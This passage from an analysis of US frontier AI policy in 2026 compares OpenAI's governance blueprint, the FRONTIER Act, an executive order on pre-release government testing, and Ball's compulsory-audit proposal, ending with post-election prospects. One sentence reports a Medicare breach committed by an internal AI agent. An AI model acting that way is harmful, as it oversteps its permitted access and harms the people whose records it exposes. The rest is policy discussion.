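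### OpenAI's blueprint and the missing institutions

OpenAI proposed its own bargain in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on June 2, two days before the Great American AI Act appeared. The paper calls for "reverse federalism," in which states develop rules first and Congress then adopts what they have in common. Federal law would build on the California, New York and Illinois laws and preempt state rules on the same frontier risks. Large developers would need a yearly outside audit, and employees could report severe risks without retaliation.

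Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend safeguards but not block a release. The developer would publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors" from liability, so its blueprint rejects the central exchange in Ball's 2025 framework. Its incident-reporting proposal is weaker than the FRONTIER Act's because it covers only incidents involving deployed models. It might not have covered the Medicare breach, which an internal agent committed 17 days after OpenAI published the blueprint.

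Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examined the blueprint line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Khan found that its most important duties depend on test methods and qualified assessors that don't yet exist. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. The blueprint also leaves "severe risk" undefined, although its evaluation and whistleblower rules rely on the term.

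Khan is especially worried that Congress could override state laws with one sentence of legislation, but might take years to build the institutions meant to replace them. During that time, developers could be free of state rules without being subject to working federal ones. Disclosure is the exception to this delay, because companies already publish frameworks and state laws already describe what should be in them.

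The FRONTIER Act has the same problem because it doesn't delay preemption. Developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and hire auditors. Very large developers would not need an IVO until a year after the government had licensed one that could take on a client. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. If it met that deadline and licensed the first IVO six months later, IVO assessments would become compulsory about two years after the bill passed. Congress could solve this by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement was in operation.

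OpenAI's proposed evaluations also depend on CAISI's capacity. With enough staff, CAISI could give the public an independent assessment before each release. If it were overworked, it would regularly miss its deadlines, and a developer could avoid assessment by waiting for them to pass. Khan points out that with only about five frontier companies to assess, government evaluators might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. This is a good argument for starting with government testing, but it holds only if Congress funds the work.

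### Did voluntary testing become an approval system?

The federal government already had a testing program of its own. President Trump signed the order creating it on June 2, 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models." A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to others, starting with trusted partners.

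Developers don't have to take part, and the order expressly says it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. But Levi and colleagues warn that a company that refuses could find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. That risk gives officials some influence over companies even without a legal penalty.

Ball thinks the program became compulsory almost immediately. According to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, he argued in June that it had become an involuntary approval system and that nobody knew what a company had to do to get a model cleared. ARI, which wants much more regulation than Ball does, made nearly the same complaint about the restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos-class models and the request to delay GPT-5.6.

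Officials intervened in both cases in June, when the agencies still had weeks to finish the test, so officials probably weren't applying a completed standard. This supports Ball's complaint that companies couldn't know the criteria. But two cases don't show that every developer needed permission, and a request to wait is different from an order. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that officials could delay an important release without publishing a reason or a standard.

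The FRONTIER Act would replace this informal pressure with a written procedure. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk." A provisional order could last up to 45 days, during which the developer could request a hearing. A final order would require written findings and could last 90 days, with renewals. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and willful ones could bring up to ten years in prison. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the same grounds by other means.

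This procedure would improve on unexplained requests from the White House, but it would give officials a lot of power. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Since a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, the Secretary could argue that any model with dangerous abilities presents one now. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. ARI's plan would make the government go to court after 72 hours, so a Republican's bill gives companies less protection here than the plan of a group that favors binding regulation.

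Officials might also avoid the procedure by citing a different reason for restricting a model, such as a threat to government computers. Congress could reduce both problems by defining "imminent" more strictly and requiring officials to explain any request to delay a release.

### Ball's new plan for auditors

In 2026, Ball proposed that auditors examine AI companies so that officials don't have to clear each model. SmarterX describes a system in which the government would certify independent auditors to check whether each company follows its own published safety framework. In a New York Times op-ed with Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, Ball wrote that Congress should "mandate audits of A.I. developers’ safety claims and processes." The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*, a hostile account of the op-ed, quotes their proposal that expert bodies overseen by the government conduct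 the audits.

These audits would be compulsory, unlike certification under Ball's 2025 framework, so developers wouldn't need a safe harbor as an incentive to take part, and neither account mentions one. The auditors would also have a smaller job, because each company would write the commitments they check. Ball still wants private experts to examine companies under government supervision, and still prefers regulating companies to regulating models.

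Compulsory audits stop a developer from leaving if standards become demanding, as it could under the 2025 system. They also do not give a private body the power to block a victim's lawsuit. But, as under SB 53, a developer could comply by promising little in its framework. To prevent this, Ball's plan needs minimum requirements for frameworks or a second judgment about whether a framework is adequate.

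The FRONTIER Act includes both but reserves the second for the largest companies. Those additions make the system safer, but they also restore the government discretion that Ball wanted to avoid. Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and a company can't decide that for the public through its own framework.

Ball proposed his plan in the same month that FAI announced his move to OpenAI. The plan resembles OpenAI's June blueprint, which also calls for yearly audits of whether a company follows its framework. The resemblance is a reason to examine the plan carefully, but it doesn't show that the job changed his mind. He had already moved away from the safe harbor in 2025, and compulsory audits would add to OpenAI's obligations.

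### Where conservatives disagree

This debate no longer divides neatly between regulating AI and leaving it alone. Ball and Obernolte both favor compulsory outside audits, while Sacks would rely on lawsuits and market pressure. Obernolte would go further than Ball's audit proposal by letting the Commerce Department suspend a model. Hawley would have government scientists do the testing.

The Dossier is more suspicious and calls the audit proposal regulatory capture, a way to protect Anthropic from competitors. This charge is weak against the FRONTIER Act, because a startup would not need a yearly audit until it had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue. It would be stronger against an audit law without such thresholds. But Khan describes audits and evaluations as a tollbooth that a growing company reaches just as it enters the frontier,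 so even a high threshold has some effect on competition.

Hammond and FAI do not appear to have taken a public position on Ball's audit plan or either Obernolte-Trahan text. Hammond's 2024 theses are compatible with the FRONTIER Act's lower tiers, but they don't show whether he would accept the Act's emergency powers or permanent preemption.

These conservatives therefore disagree less about whether Washington should replace the states than about who should act once it has.

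### After the November elections

By September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu 2026) called consensus on federal regulation "almost unimaginable this year." The FRONTIER Act will expire with the current Congress in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

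Democrats then won both houses in November (Franzen 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects the new Congress to pass a stronger bill early in 2027, with compulsory testing and approval for the most powerful models and narrower preemption. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees an opening for light rules instead, because the president can veto any bill.

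The likely seat counts help explain why they disagree. The morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might finish with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. With 56 senators, Democrats would need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. If everyone voted, overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and at least 29 in the House.

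Hashim thinks Trump might sign a strong bill anyway, partly because companies will soften their opposition. They have already moved in that direction. VandeHei and Allen reported in December that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked on the same day for strict limits. Those requests make it harder for the White House to argue that regulation would be imposed on an unwilling industry. But OpenAI and Amodei disagree about state laws, since OpenAI wants federal law to preempt them and Amodei mostly wants it to set a minimum.

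Preemption is now the main thing Democrats can offer in exchange for the president's signature. They have less reason than before to accept the June draft's terms, but they probably can't enact a law without either Trump or many Republicans. A compromise could preempt only the state rules that federal law replaces, and only once the federal replacements are working.
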